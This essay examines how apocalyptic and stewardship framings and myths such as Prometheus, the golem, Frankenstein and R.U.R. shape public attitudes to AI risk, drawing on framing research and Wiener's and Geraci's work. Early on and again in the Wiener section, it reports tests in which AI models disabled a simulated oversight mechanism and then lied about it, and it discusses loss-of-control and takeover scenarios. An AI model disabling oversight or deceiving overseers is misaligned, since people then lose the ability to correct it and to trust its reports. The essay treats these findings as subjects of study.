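# Fear and Stewardship in Stories about AI: How Religion and Myth Shape Public Attitudes to AI Risk

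## Terms and questions: fear, stewardship and trust in AI

People often talk about artificial intelligence (AI) in language much older than computers. Engineers, clergy, novelists and politicians compare it to the end of the world, to a creature that turns on its maker, or to a gift that brings duties. Scholars of religion, communication and public opinion study where these comparisons come from and whether they affect what people fear, whom they trust and which laws they want. Two ways of describing AI recur in the debate. In an apocalyptic framing, a technology suddenly ends the present order, in ruin, salvation or both. In a stewardship framing, the technology is entrusted to people, who must develop it with care and answer for the results.

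Writers can use the same laboratory finding in an apocalyptic story or a stewardship story. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes tests in which researchers told AI models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then produced false statements about what they had done. An apocalyptic writer might report that the machines have started to deceive us and that human rule is ending, while a writer concerned with stewardship might report that developers have found a serious fault in their own work before it did harm, and have a duty to the public to fix it.

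Both versions describe the same test, but they differ on who seems to be in charge, how much time is left, and what ought to happen next. The apocalyptic version omits the instruction to succeed at all costs and the fact that the oversight was simulated, while the stewardship version omits the fact that nobody yet has a dependable method for making such a repair.

### What a frame does

To frame a subject is to select some parts of it and make them more salient, so as to promote a view of the problem, its cause, its morality or its remedy. This classic definition comes from Entman's *Framing* (1993), which gives the example of American news during the Cold War. Reporters identified certain foreign civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels for them, condemned the aggression as atheistic and commended American support for the other side.

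Wording alone can change people's choices. Entman retells an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose the certain option. Kahneman and Tversky then described the same programmes by how many people would die. Under the first, 400 would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. With this wording, 22 percent chose the certain option.

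The arithmetic is identical under both wordings, but descriptions of AI rarely match this closely. "Human rule is ending" is also a prediction, so a reader who becomes more worried after reading it may have believed the prediction rather than reacted to the wording. An experiment that compares an apocalyptic message with a stewardship message has to hold the facts constant to separate the effect of framing from the effect of information.

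Entman also places frames in four locations: the communicator, the text, the receiver and the wider culture. A frame that a researcher finds in a text may therefore not affect readers, because they bring their own frames. He cites AIDS polls in which a majority supported the rights of people with the disease when the question stressed civil liberties, and supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. He adds that someone with firm convictions about civil liberties might reject testing however the question was worded.

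### Apocalypse as revelation and consolation

The word "apocalypse" comes from the Greek *apokalypsis*, which means a revelation or unveiling, as Bible Odyssey's *What is an apocalypse* explains. The Greek word opens the book of Revelation, which dates from the late first century. The *Critical Dictionary of Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements* (CDAMM) traces how "apocalypse" later came to mean disaster. In 1894 John Swinton wrote of "prophecies of approaching apocalypse", and in 1940 an American periodical described Washington as worried about apocalypse across the Atlantic, meaning the war in Europe. The dictionary's working definition now includes secular expectations of global catastrophe and of a radical transformation of society.

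*Revelation as an apocalypse* (van Niekerk and van Eck, 2025), a review of the scholarship, starts from the definition of an apocalypse that biblical scholars have widely accepted since 1979: a story in which an otherworldly being reveals to a human both a coming salvation and a supernatural world. In 1986 David Hellholm proposed adding that an apocalypse addresses "a group in crisis" for the purpose of "exhortation and/or consolation". On this reading, John of Patmos was telling hard-pressed communities that God remained in control and that they should hold out. An article in America Magazine, written for general readers, likewise says that the texts were chiefly meant to help people through their own troubled times, and that forecasting was secondary. Much modern talk about an AI apocalypse describes the catastrophe without offering any comfort. Writers on AI and robotics who include both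 come close to the pattern that the scholar of religion Robert Geraci calls Apocalyptic AI.

The historical determinism of the ancient outlook matters especially for the comparison with stewardship. The St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology (SAET) lists it among the marks of apocalypticism, along with an imminent crisis and the final triumph of good. Van Niekerk and van Eck report a related contrast from Paul Hanson, in which the prophets of Israel set God's plan in the history and politics of their day, while apocalyptic writers, who were more pessimistic about both, recast it in otherworldly and future terms. In the apocalyptic view, people do not control the course of history, but they can still choose how to behave while they wait, since exhorting them would otherwise make no sense.

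Stewardship has no such famous genre. The closest frame in *A Typology of Frames Specific to Science-Related Issues*, a list of frames for science debates by the communication scholars Nisbet and Scheufele, is "public accountability", which concerns ownership, control and the responsible use or abuse of power. A stewardship framing adds someone the developer must answer to. For the Christian brain scientist Donald MacKay, that was God; in secular versions, it is the public or future generations.

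### Loss of control and existential risk

Apocalyptic descriptions of AI commonly center on loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems they have built. Official definitions vary in strictness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A model that ignores directions but that its owner can still unplug might meet the European definition and fall well short of the report's.

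*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts as loss of control both AI systems actively undermining the people who oversee them and people passively ceding control. In the passive case, people keep delegating decisions until they can't take them back. Because there is no monster, this fits a story about negligent stewards better than an apocalyptic one.

Existential risk means a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. It overlaps with loss of control but is not the same. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that an irreversible loss of control need not end in extinction, though it would probably lock in a worse future. People could also create an existential risk without losing control of an AI, for example by using it to engineer a pandemic.

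Experts disagree widely about how likely humans are to lose control of AI, the event feared in apocalyptic stories. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) discusses this as a problem of allocating scarce government resources. It finds loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible but still recommends that institutions keep monitoring the capabilities that could lead to them, partly because better measurement guards against both overreaction and inaction.

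People who argue about fears of AI often confuse where a fear comes from with whether it is justified and how it affects the people who hear it. For example, according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Alan Turing mentioned machines taking control only once, in a posthumously published piece that cited *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872. The citation is evidence of where Turing found the image, but not of whether machines will escape control, which depends on what they can do, what they tend to do and where people deploy them. It also doesn't show whether newspaper readers who meet the comparison today become more afraid, become less afraid or lose interest.

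### Outcome and agency

Contrasting apocalypse with stewardship mixes two questions, whether the expected outcome is good or bad and whether people can still do anything about it. Nisbet and Scheufele's list, for example, has a single entry, "Pandora's box / Frankenstein's monster / runaway science", that covers both a call for precaution and the belief that "action is futile". A researcher who applied that label to newspaper articles would group a campaigner for an AI treaty with someone who has given up.

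Separating the questions gives four combinations. Most of the examples below come from *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025), which compares manifestos by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen; and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which works on AI's present harms.

| | People can still change the course | People cannot change the course |
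|---|---|---|
| **Bad outcome** | MIRI: superintelligent AI will destroy humanity unless governments create a global "off switch" | The view that AI's harms run so deep that governing it is futile |
| **Good outcome** | DAIR: communities can build better technology and refuse harmful systems | The futurist Ray Kurzweil: AI will inevitably surpass human intelligence, to humanity's benefit |

MIRI makes an apocalyptic prediction but calls for something close to stewardship, so the two framings are not opposites. A stewardship framing assumes that people can act, without specifying how bad things may get. An apocalyptic framing predicts a drastic end that people may or may not be able to prevent.

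Oldenburg and Papyshev would resist this. They call MIRI's narrative "explicitly fatalistic", and they find determinism in all three manifestos because each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its own remedy. But a warning that disaster will happen unless people act is not fatalistic. Someone who shouts that the car will hit the wall unless the driver brakes thinks the crash can be avoided. Oldenburg and Papyshev's worry has more force as a claim about audiences, since people who are offered one difficult remedy and very little time may conclude that nothing can be done, though this needs to be tested.

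Andreessen fits the table badly. He promises abundance, treats markets and technology as the only way to achieve it, urges entrepreneurs to build, and casts regulators as obstacles. He gives entrepreneurs plenty of agency but voters rather little. Anyone who claims that people can still act therefore needs to specify which people.

### From tradition to policy

People who claim that religion or myth shapes attitudes to AI usually assume a causal chain. A tradition supplies stories, communicators take frames from them, the frames change the audience's attitudes, and those attitudes lead to support for policies. Each link needs its own kind of evidence, and strong evidence for one link does not show that the next one holds.

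The evidence for tradition's influence on stories is historical and literary. Scholars compare plots and look for borrowing. Resemblance alone is weak evidence, because two authors can independently think of a creation that disobeys its maker. A citation like Turing's is better evidence of borrowing.

Studying how stories shape frames requires analysing public texts and interviewing the people who produce them. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, modelled the topics in 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, and interviewed 57 AI professionals. They describe three debates in which people contest frames, including one over whether to slow AI down or speed it up. They also use the sociological idea of resonance, which holds that a frame spreads further when it suits people's everyday experience or cultural heritage.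 Religious tradition could plausibly contribute to that resonance. Such data can show which frames are in circulation, but not that a reader changed her mind.

Some frames become established in institutions. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, calls the result a sociotechnical imaginary. Oldenburg and Papyshev quote her definition of imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people think science and technology can bring about. A frame belongs to a particular presentation, such as a speech or an article, while an imaginary belongs to a group and outlasts any one of them. Oldenburg and Papyshev apply the term to dreaded futures, which stretches the definition, though most warnings imply some future worth protecting. They cite a study by Bareis and Katzenbach of policy documents from China, the United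 States, France and Germany, all of which presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Oldenburg and Papyshev admit they don't know whether such ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or something else, and they suggest interviews to find out.

The best way to test how a frame affects attitudes is a framing experiment, in which researchers randomly assign people to different messages and then compare their answers. Cobb (2005), in *Framing Effects on Public Opinion about Nanotechnology*, ran one within a national survey of Americans. The frames shifted opinions consistently, but not very far. Frames about specific risks and benefits had larger effects than frames about the general merits of science. If the same is true of AI, and it may not be, a grand story about human pride could have less effect than a plain statement of what might go wrong.

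To find out how attitudes to AI relate to policy support, researchers need surveys that measure both, preferably in the same people over time, or experiments that ask about laws as well as feelings. A correlation alone doesn't show which influences the other, since people who already want strict rules may find frightening stories more convincing.

Surveys that compare religious and non-religious people do not measure the steps between a tradition and an attitude, so a difference in worry about AI might come from stories heard in church, or from age, schooling or politics. A tradition can also both supply a frame and shape how a listener interprets it. Someone with an end-times belief, the belief that the world as we know it will end, often soon and by divine plan, may understand a warning about extinction quite differently from a secular engineer.

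### Concern, trust and support for regulation

"Attitude to AI" covers at least four things. Concern is how worried someone is. Trust in AI systems is being willing to rely on what they produce. Trust in developers is being willing to rely on the companies and scientists behind those systems. Support for regulation is wanting governments to set binding rules, and it depends partly on trust in governments. When pollsters ask only whether people "trust AI", respondents have to decide for themselves who or what the question is about.

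A single message can move these in different directions. Suppose a company announces that it found dangerous behaviour in its own model and delayed the release. Listeners might become more worried about AI and more trusting of the company. If they conclude that responsible people are handling the problem, they might also see less need for a law, which a bishop preaching stewardship would be unlikely to want. A scandal over how a company treats its users could damage trust in the company while people keep relying on its chatbot every day.

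More trust is not always better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants on an AI-assisted annotation task, people were less likely to correct the AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they held more favourable attitudes towards AI. The finding about attitudes is a correlation, so it does not prove that a reassuring message would make people careless, but it is a reason not to judge a message successful just because it raises trust.

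## Myths about makers who lose control of what they make

Quite different things go wrong in the stories of Prometheus, the golem and Frankenstein, and in the oldest of them nobody loses control of a creation. Writers on AI still often treat them as versions of a single story in which a maker loses control of what he made. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks fears of AI are overblown, puts Pandora, the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein in the same list of scares as the Y2K bug and nanotechnological grey goo.

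### Prometheus and Pandora

The Greek poet Hesiod, who lived around 700 BC, told the story of Prometheus in the *Theogony* and *Works and Days*. Prometheus cheats Zeus over the division of a sacrificed ox, so Zeus withholds fire from humans. Prometheus steals it and carries it off in a hollow fennel stalk. Zeus chains him up and sends an eagle to eat his liver, which grows back every night.

Zeus punishes humans differently. He orders the smith god Hephaestus to mould a woman, Pandora, from earth and water. Hermes delivers her to Prometheus's brother Epimetheus, who has forgotten a warning never to accept a gift from Zeus. She opens a jar and releases sickness, toil and other evils, but hope stays inside.

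Pandora is an artificial being, but she never escapes her maker's control. Zeus made her to hurt people, and she did. Talos, the bronze giant of a Greek epic of the third century BC, also does what he was made for when he throws boulders at invaders of Crete. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) describes him as the first "killer robot". If either tale resembles a worry about AI, it is the worry that someone powerful will build a weapon and use it.

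In Hesiod's version of the Prometheus myth, the offence is taking fire, and the fire itself does no harm. Someone who calls a technology "Promethean" is therefore claiming that people had no right to it, which is different from claiming that it is unsafe. The claim also assumes that the gods guard their secrets jealously, an assumption Donald MacKay criticised.

### The golem

The word "golem" comes from Psalm 139, where it means something like a shapeless mass or an embryo. According to Cathy Gelbin's *The Golem* (2021), Jewish mystics in the medieval German-speaking lands applied it to a silent man of clay whom a sage would bring to life with a Hebrew incantation. They believed the ritual would initiate the sage into the knowledge of divine creation. Disobedient golems came later, and Rubin (2013) notes that even in early modern stories the makers very rarely have trouble controlling a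 golem.

Gelbin traces the familiar plot to a letter by the Christian poet Christoph Arnold, printed in 1674. In Arnold's account, Polish Jews make golems to do housework. Each golem wears an amulet with the Hebrew word *emet*, "truth", and grows a little every day. When it becomes stronger than its makers, they erase the first letter, leaving *met*, "death", and it collapses. One maker, Rabbi Elias, waits too long. His golem has grown so tall that he can barely reach the amulet, and when he stops it, it falls and crushes him.

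Jewish Journal's *Of Monsters and Minyans* quotes a milder version from Rabbi Jacob Emden, who was descended from this rabbi through his father. In it, his ancestor sees the golem growing, fears it will destroy the universe and pulls God's name from its forehead. He escapes with a scarred face.

From the 1830s, Jewish writers in Prague credited a more famous rabbi, the sixteenth-century Judah Löw, with making the golem. In the version retold in The Wilson Quarterly's *Ignorance and Bliss*, Löw animates the golem with a slip of paper bearing God's name and removes it every Friday evening so the golem can rest on the Sabbath, but one Friday he forgets. The golem is not dangerous in every version. Gelbin describes an 1846 telling in which Löw is a skilled mechanic, the golem is an automaton and the rabbi comes to no harm. According to Rubin, the Prague legend fully developed only in the twentieth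 century.

Christian authors told the early versions of the runaway golem story as evidence of Jewish sorcery, and Gelbin argues that German Romantic writers used the golem to project their unease about the industrial age onto Jews. Some of the fear in the story was fear of Jews, so people who cite it as ancient Jewish wisdom about technology have the history partly wrong.

In Arnold's version, the golem grows until its off switch is out of reach. In the Prague legend, the rabbi can reach the switch but forgets to use it. The literary scholar Jeremy Dauber, writing in Sapir (2023), a Jewish journal of ideas, argues that a more careful rabbi would have fared no better, because making a golem requires God's name, which was never under human control.

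### The apprentice, the creature and the robots

In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797), a boy whose master is out enchants a broom to fetch water. The tub overflows, but the boy has forgotten the word that stops the broom. He splits it with an axe, and both halves keep fetching water until the sorcerer comes home and stops them with a sentence. The broom never disobeys, and the sorcerer uses the same magic safely. The boy's mistake was to start something he didn't know how to stop. Some Jewish writers in the 1840s suggested that Goethe had taken the idea from the golem. Gelbin is more confident that the poem was a model for later golem tales.

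In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein builds a creature from dead bodies, brings it to life and abandons it, horrified by its appearance. The creature learns to speak by listening to a family through a wall, but people who see it drive it away. After killing Victor's young brother, it asks Victor to make it a companion. Victor agrees but destroys the companion before finishing it, and the creature responds by killing his best friend and his bride.

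Readers disagree about what Victor did wrong. In the usual interpretation, which fits the novel's subtitle, *The Modern Prometheus*, he steals the power over life and death from the gods, makes a new race and suffers for it. An essay in Church Life Journal, a Catholic periodical, describes this interpretation but instead compares the novel with ancient Near Eastern myths in which a god creates order by beating down chaos. On this reading, Victor's fault is that he treats the world as raw material, a habit that sooner or later extends to people. Anne Foerst, a theologian who worked with robot builders at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has a simpler explanation. "His creator left him right away," she told Dreifus (2000) in *Do Androids Dream?*, and she asked where the creature was supposed to have learned goodness.

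The historian Robert Skidelsky (2024), in *A Tale of Frankenstein*, mentions this explanation but reads the novel mainly as a warning against hubris, and he applies that warning to people now trying to build superintelligent machines. He quotes Victor's dying advice to avoid ambition, even in science. In the novel, Victor then partly retracts this advice, saying that another may succeed where he failed. The plot supports Foerst's reading more than Skidelsky allows, since the creature turns violent only after everyone has rejected it.

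Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. A factory sells artificial workers, and governments buy them as soldiers. The robots revolt and kill everyone except one man, who eventually gives the world to a pair of robots in love. Gelbin reports that Čapek called the robot "the Golem made flesh by mass production". Čapek also said that industry controls the people who think they are its masters, and that robots have to be produced because they are a war industry. The humans in *R.U.R.* are therefore wrong both to enslave their workers and to build an economy that depends on making more of them.

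No single precaution would have prevented all these disasters. Epimetheus should have refused Pandora. The apprentice should have learned how to stop the spell before he cast it, and Arnold's rabbi should have erased the letter on the golem's forehead while he could still reach it. Frankenstein's creature needed somebody to bring it up. A better off switch would have saved the people in *R.U.R.*, but only by helping them keep the robots as slaves, so a reader who sympathises with the robots will want a different remedy. Comparing AI to Frankenstein or the golem is therefore not enough to establish what anyone should do about it.

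### Norbert Wiener and the literal-minded machine

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), the American mathematician Norbert Wiener used several of these tales to make an argument about engineering. Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Despite the title, the golem has only a small part in the book, and Wiener bases his argument on stories about wishes.

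He starts with machines that learn, such as a checkers program Arthur Samuel had written at IBM. Such a program scores each legal move by rules of thumb, such as how many pieces it would keep and how freely they could move, and picks the highest-scoring move. It learns by changing how it plays to do better by some criterion. In checkers the criterion is easy to state, because everyone agrees on what winning is.

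Wiener then retells W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw". A couple acquire a talisman that grants three wishes, and the husband wishes for £200. Soon a man from the factory where their son works comes to tell them that the son has died in an accident and that the company is offering them £200. They wish him back, hear knocking at the door in the dark and use the last wish to send him away. Wiener concludes that magic is dangerous because it grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for".

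Wiener expected learning machines to be literal in the same way. A machine programmed to win a war game will pursue victory as its program defines it, even if that means exterminating its own side, unless the programmer has included survival in the definition. He suspected that the United States and the Soviet Union were toying with the idea of letting such machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons.

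People have always asked for the wrong things, but they usually get a chance to notice because they work towards a goal in stages, compare each result with what they had hoped for, and turn back if they don't like it. They lose that chance if a machine does all the checking itself and nobody can inspect it until it has finished. Wiener said he would hate to ride on the first trial of a self-steering car unless it had a handle for taking over if it headed for a tree. He thought fail-safe devices useful but insufficient, because engineers can only design them for dangers they have already recognised.

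Wiener's remedy was to keep people involved in the process. A translator could correct a translating machine as it learned, and a diagnostic machine could assist a doctor without completing the diagnosis alone. This works when somebody is competent to judge the results. It is weakest for nuclear war, the case that worried Wiener most. He pointed out that nobody is competent to judge the results there, because nobody has ever fought a war with nuclear weapons on both sides.

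Part of the book is about the people who want such machines, whom Wiener calls gadget worshippers. He suspects that many of them hope to avoid responsibility for dangerous decisions, as members of a firing squad do when some of their rifles hold blanks. He mentions *R.U.R.* here to show the appeal of a subordinate who never talks back, and ignores the revolt. He comes close to a stewardship framing when he argues that using great powers for base purposes is the moral equivalent of sorcery, whether or not one believes in God.

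The tales illustrate Wiener's argument but aren't evidence for it. His point about criteria doesn't depend on Jacobs's story, and it would be wrong if machines turned out to infer the conditions that people leave unstated. The analogy is also imperfect. In Jacobs's story, the wishes go wrong by design because a holy man enchanted the paw to prove the folly of defying fate, whereas nobody builds a war-gaming program to teach that lesson. Wiener's account also covers only part of the test in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It fits the models that disabled the simulated oversight, since "at all costs" left out a condition that mattered, but it doesn't explain the false statements that followed, which have no parallel in Goethe's story of the broom that floods the house.

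Pinker sees much the same stories as a reason for calm. He argues that disaster scenarios can always "find a worried, technophobic, or morbidly fascinated audience", and that the ones about AI project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. This is a fair objection to anyone who expects machines to rebel because they do so in plays. It doesn't apply to Wiener, whose machine has no desire to dominate anybody. A long list of old scares may show that people alarm easily, but each new alarm still has to be checked.

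### Golem-making as prayer

Anne Foerst, a Lutheran minister who advised the builders of two humanoid robots at MIT, Cog and Kismet, reads the golem tradition with very little dread. In Berkeley Groks' *Deus ex Machina. Interview with Anne Foerst* (2004), she says that some people build robots to equal God, while others want to find out what makes us human by trying to rebuild us, and their failures increase their admiration for God's creation. She says that making a man out of clay, as in the golem stories, "is actually a prayer".

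In an interview reprinted by Glenn (2012), in *BRAINIAC Q&A (17)*, Foerst quotes Psalm 139 as saying that God made the speaker "as a golem in my mother's womb". On her reading, people are themselves golems, and their maker loves them despite their faults. In *Cog, a Humanoid Robot, and the Question of the Image of God*, Foerst (1998) argues that building Cog need not be an attempt to be like God, because it can come from the imagination God gave people.

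This fits the medieval ritual, as Gelbin describes it, much better than the Prague legend. Ambrus, in *The Golem Legend and the Enigma of Facebook* (2020), also describes golem-making as a re-enactment of God's creation of humans, and says the golem became a magic servant only in modern times. Foerst is talking mostly about the ritual and Wiener about the servant, so they disagree less than it first appears.

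These accounts differ over whether a good motive protects the maker. Montgomery (2006), reviewing Foerst's *God in the Machine*, reports that in the book golems can get out of hand if the maker's intention is not "pure and worshipful of God". Wiener's examples suggest that a good motive doesn't protect the maker. The couple with the monkey's paw are decent people who want a modest sum, and one condition missing from their wish is enough to ruin them. Dauber goes further, arguing that even the most devout rabbi is using a power beyond his control.

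Another weakness of Foerst's case for humility is that it relies on the machines failing. She told Dreifus that the most brilliant robot was still dumber than an insect, and in *Embodied AI, Creation, and Cog* she admitted that she did not expect Cog to succeed (Foerst, 1998). Builders have good reason to admire a newborn baby when their machine can barely coordinate its arms, but they may become proud instead if it works. Foerst's reading of *Frankenstein* is stronger, because a maker who stays with the creature and pays attention to it may notice trouble early, whatever his reasons for making it.

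### Cave and Dihal's hopes and fears

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal's *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) surveys 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and groups its findings into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
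| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against us |

Control connects the hopes and fears in stories about AI. An owner who commands an army of robots has dominance, but if he loses command of them, he faces an uprising. This link explains why the same invention can attract and frighten the same person. It also shows that these stories are not simply gloomy.

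*R.U.R.* fits the scheme almost perfectly, since its robots promise ease and military power and end up replacing everyone. The monkey's paw fits badly. It belongs with gratification, but the couple suffer because they made the wrong wish, not because they no longer need each other. Cave and Dihal's idea of control could cover this if it includes control over what one has actually asked for, as well as command over a rebellious servant. A researcher who counted only uprisings in newspaper stories about AI would miss this kind of failure, which Wiener thought most likely.

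### Whether the stories make people afraid

Cave and Dihal argue that such perceptions, which may be quite detached from the real technology, can influence how people develop, deploy and regulate AI. The anthropologist Beth Singler goes further in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, saying that most AI stories are by and for young white men and that this "directly influences AI researchers". Such influence is plausible, but a survey of texts shows only which images were available, not who absorbed them or what they felt afterwards.

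Dihal's more concrete example in the same article is a 100-page US Navy report that refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The reference is good evidence that a story reached an institution, but not evidence of fear, since Asimov's laws are rules for keeping robots safe.

Fear of technology may also shape the stories. Vudka (2020), in *Golem in the age of artificial intelligence*, says that the technophobia of the industrial revolution inspired *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.*, in which case the fear came before the stories. The stories could still have kept the fear alive or given it a shape without having caused it. A speaker's mention of Frankenstein also does not necessarily mean that the novel frightened them. Skidelsky's lecture presents the themes of a book he had just published about machines and humanity, and Shelley's title gave him a short way to express a worry he already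 had.

Some of the fear may come from the machines themselves. Foerst recalled that non-technical audiences found Kismet, a robot with a mobile face and big eyes, both more fascinating and more frightening than the robot Cog. She thought they were afraid of their own feelings towards something they knew was a machine. They were reacting to a face in front of them, although Asimov's name for the widespread hostility to humanoid robots, the "Frankenstein complex", suggests a literary cause. Foerst's evidence is anecdotal, and some people in her audiences had surely seen films about robots, which may also have influenced their reactions.

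A survey like the one Cave and Dihal ran in Britain with Kate Coughlan can't easily separate these explanations, because it doesn't show whether the stories or the worry came first. Comparisons with Japan, where stories about friendly robots are common, are hard to interpret because the countries differ in many other ways.

Knowing a story well doesn't guarantee fear. Gershom Scholem, the leading historian of Kabbalah, had studied the golem legends in detail, including those in which the golem injures its maker. In 1965 he named a new computer at Israel's Weizmann Institute after the golem. He said in his speech that the old golem was built from the 22 letters of the Hebrew alphabet and the new one from only 0 and 1, and he thought the new one could "well compete with the Golem of Prague". Foerst says that several leading early AI researchers likewise saw the golem-makers as their ancestors.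 These scholars and engineers had heard how the story ends and built the machines anyway, though they had more reason than most people to like computers.

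## The apocalyptic pattern in writing about AI

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted that machines would soon surpass human intelligence and that people would live forever by copying their minds into the machines. Robert Geraci calls this kind of writing Apocalyptic AI because he thinks it repeats the plot of the Jewish and Christian apocalypses with technology in God's place.

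### From Revelation to Moravec and Kurzweil

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), Geraci argued that early Jewish and Christian apocalypses have three main elements: alienation from the present world, hope for a heavenly new one, and the expectation that God will give people purified bodies fit to live in it. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he found all three in Moravec's and Kurzweil's books.

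The ancient writers were alienated because evil forces made good people suffer. Moravec and Kurzweil complain instead that the body makes people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades. In *Mind Children* (1988), whose title presents machines as humanity's offspring, Moravec calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of personal death.

In the ancient books, God will soon defeat evil and establish a perfect kingdom. Moravec and Kurzweil expect the new world to follow the Singularity, the moment when machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence. Moravec's *Robot* (1999) predicts a period of "comfortable tribalism" for humans, which Geraci compares to the Garden of Eden. Machines then spread through the universe, leaving behind "a subtler world, with less action and even more thought". Kurzweil likewise expects the universe's "dumb" matter to become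 "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence". Geraci sees a parallel with the two stages of Christian prophecy, in which Jesus reigns on earth for a thousand years before God replaces it.

In writing about AI, the uploaded mind takes the place of the purified body. Moravec and Kurzweil hold that a person is a pattern of neural activity, so a machine that runs the same pattern is the same person. Since anyone can copy a pattern, an uploaded person need never die. By the same reasoning, they say, a powerful enough computer could "resurrect" the dead by simulating them in detail. But a computer could run two copies at once, and two people having separate conversations can't both be the same person.

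The ancient writers were certain of all this because they believed God had planned it. Kurzweil bases his certainty on what he calls the Law of Accelerating Returns. It generalises Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. At that rate, the number grows 32-fold in a decade and about a thousandfold in two decades. Kurzweil thinks that orderly systems, including human culture, grow exponentially, and that people who expect human-level machines to take centuries are assuming that progress happens at a constant rate.

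The parallel is close but not exact. Paul promised the dead better bodies, while Moravec's uploaded minds eventually do without physical bodies. Moravec's story also has no judgment, because nobody in it is wicked. Kevin Warwick, another author on Geraci's list, expects people to keep their bodies and add computers to their brains.

Geraci also makes the stronger claim that these beliefs "are the result of" Jewish and Christian apocalyptic beliefs. Kurzweil supports this claim when he calls the work a "spiritual quest" and writes of the need for a new religion. But almost all these authors reject the biblical God, and Geraci concedes that nobody could have predicted mind uploading by studying ancient Christianity. The wish to avoid death could also explain these beliefs, and people who have never read Revelation share it. Geraci's comparison with Japan, where he finds a different mixture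 of religion and robotics, makes religious influence more plausible but does not rule out other causes.

### How the idea spread

Geraci thinks popular science books spread the idea and that their authors gained cultural authority by using religious themes of salvation. Novelists then made uploading familiar, even in stories where it goes badly. Charles Stross wrote about domineering machines that use uploaded human minds as currency, and Cory Doctorow made uploading the key to a murder at Disneyland. Journalists profiled Kurzweil, and Congress invited him to speak in favour of a nanotechnology funding bill that became law in 2003. In 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine for engineers with a circulation of more than 385,000, devoted a special report to the Singularity. When Kurzweil helped found Singularity University at a NASA research park, more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on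 its first graduate programme.

Much of this evidence shows that people had heard of the idea, not that they believed it. Most contributors to the *Spectrum* report thought the Singularity was very distant or impossible. In Geraci's survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30 percent had read at least one of the books. But at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec worked, many people told Geraci they had never discussed the claims. In his 2010 book, also called *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci describes the hope of uploading as commonplace, but in his article he writes more cautiously that mind uploading is not yet a household word.

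It is harder still to show that religion caused the popularity. Some applicants to Singularity University may have wanted salvation, but its vice-chancellor offered executives a "forward looking radar" for their businesses. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare how readers from different religious backgrounds responded to the same book.

### What predictions of catastrophe keep and drop

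The writers Geraci studies are optimists. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded the discussion forum LessWrong and works with MIRI, argues that if anyone builds superintelligent AI, everyone will die. His prediction follows only part of the apocalyptic pattern.

| | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil | Predictions of AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in history | God will soon intervene | The Singularity will soon arrive | Superintelligent AI may soon arrive |
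| Who sees it coming | Seers who receive a revelation | Technologists who extend trends | Researchers who reason about how AI would behave |
| Judgement | God separates the righteous from the wicked | None | None, since everyone dies alike |
| Rescue | Certain for the righteous | Certain, through uploading | Possible, if people act in time |

The AI apocalypse offers little consolation because it lacks divine justice. John of Patmos could tell persecuted Christians that God would reward them for holding out, but a researcher who spends her life warning about AI would die with everyone who ignored her. John's readers also could not prevent the end, whereas Yudkowsky warns about AI because he wants governments to prevent it.

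In this respect he is closer to the Hebrew prophets than to Revelation. In the book of Jonah, the prophet announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, the people repent, and God spares the city.

Yudkowsky still hopes for paradise, however. In 2000 he wrote that the Singularity was a good thing and that people should help bring it about. When asked more recently how many people could be allowed to die to prevent superintelligent AI, he replied that there should be enough survivors to rebuild the population, because there would still be "a chance of reaching the stars someday".

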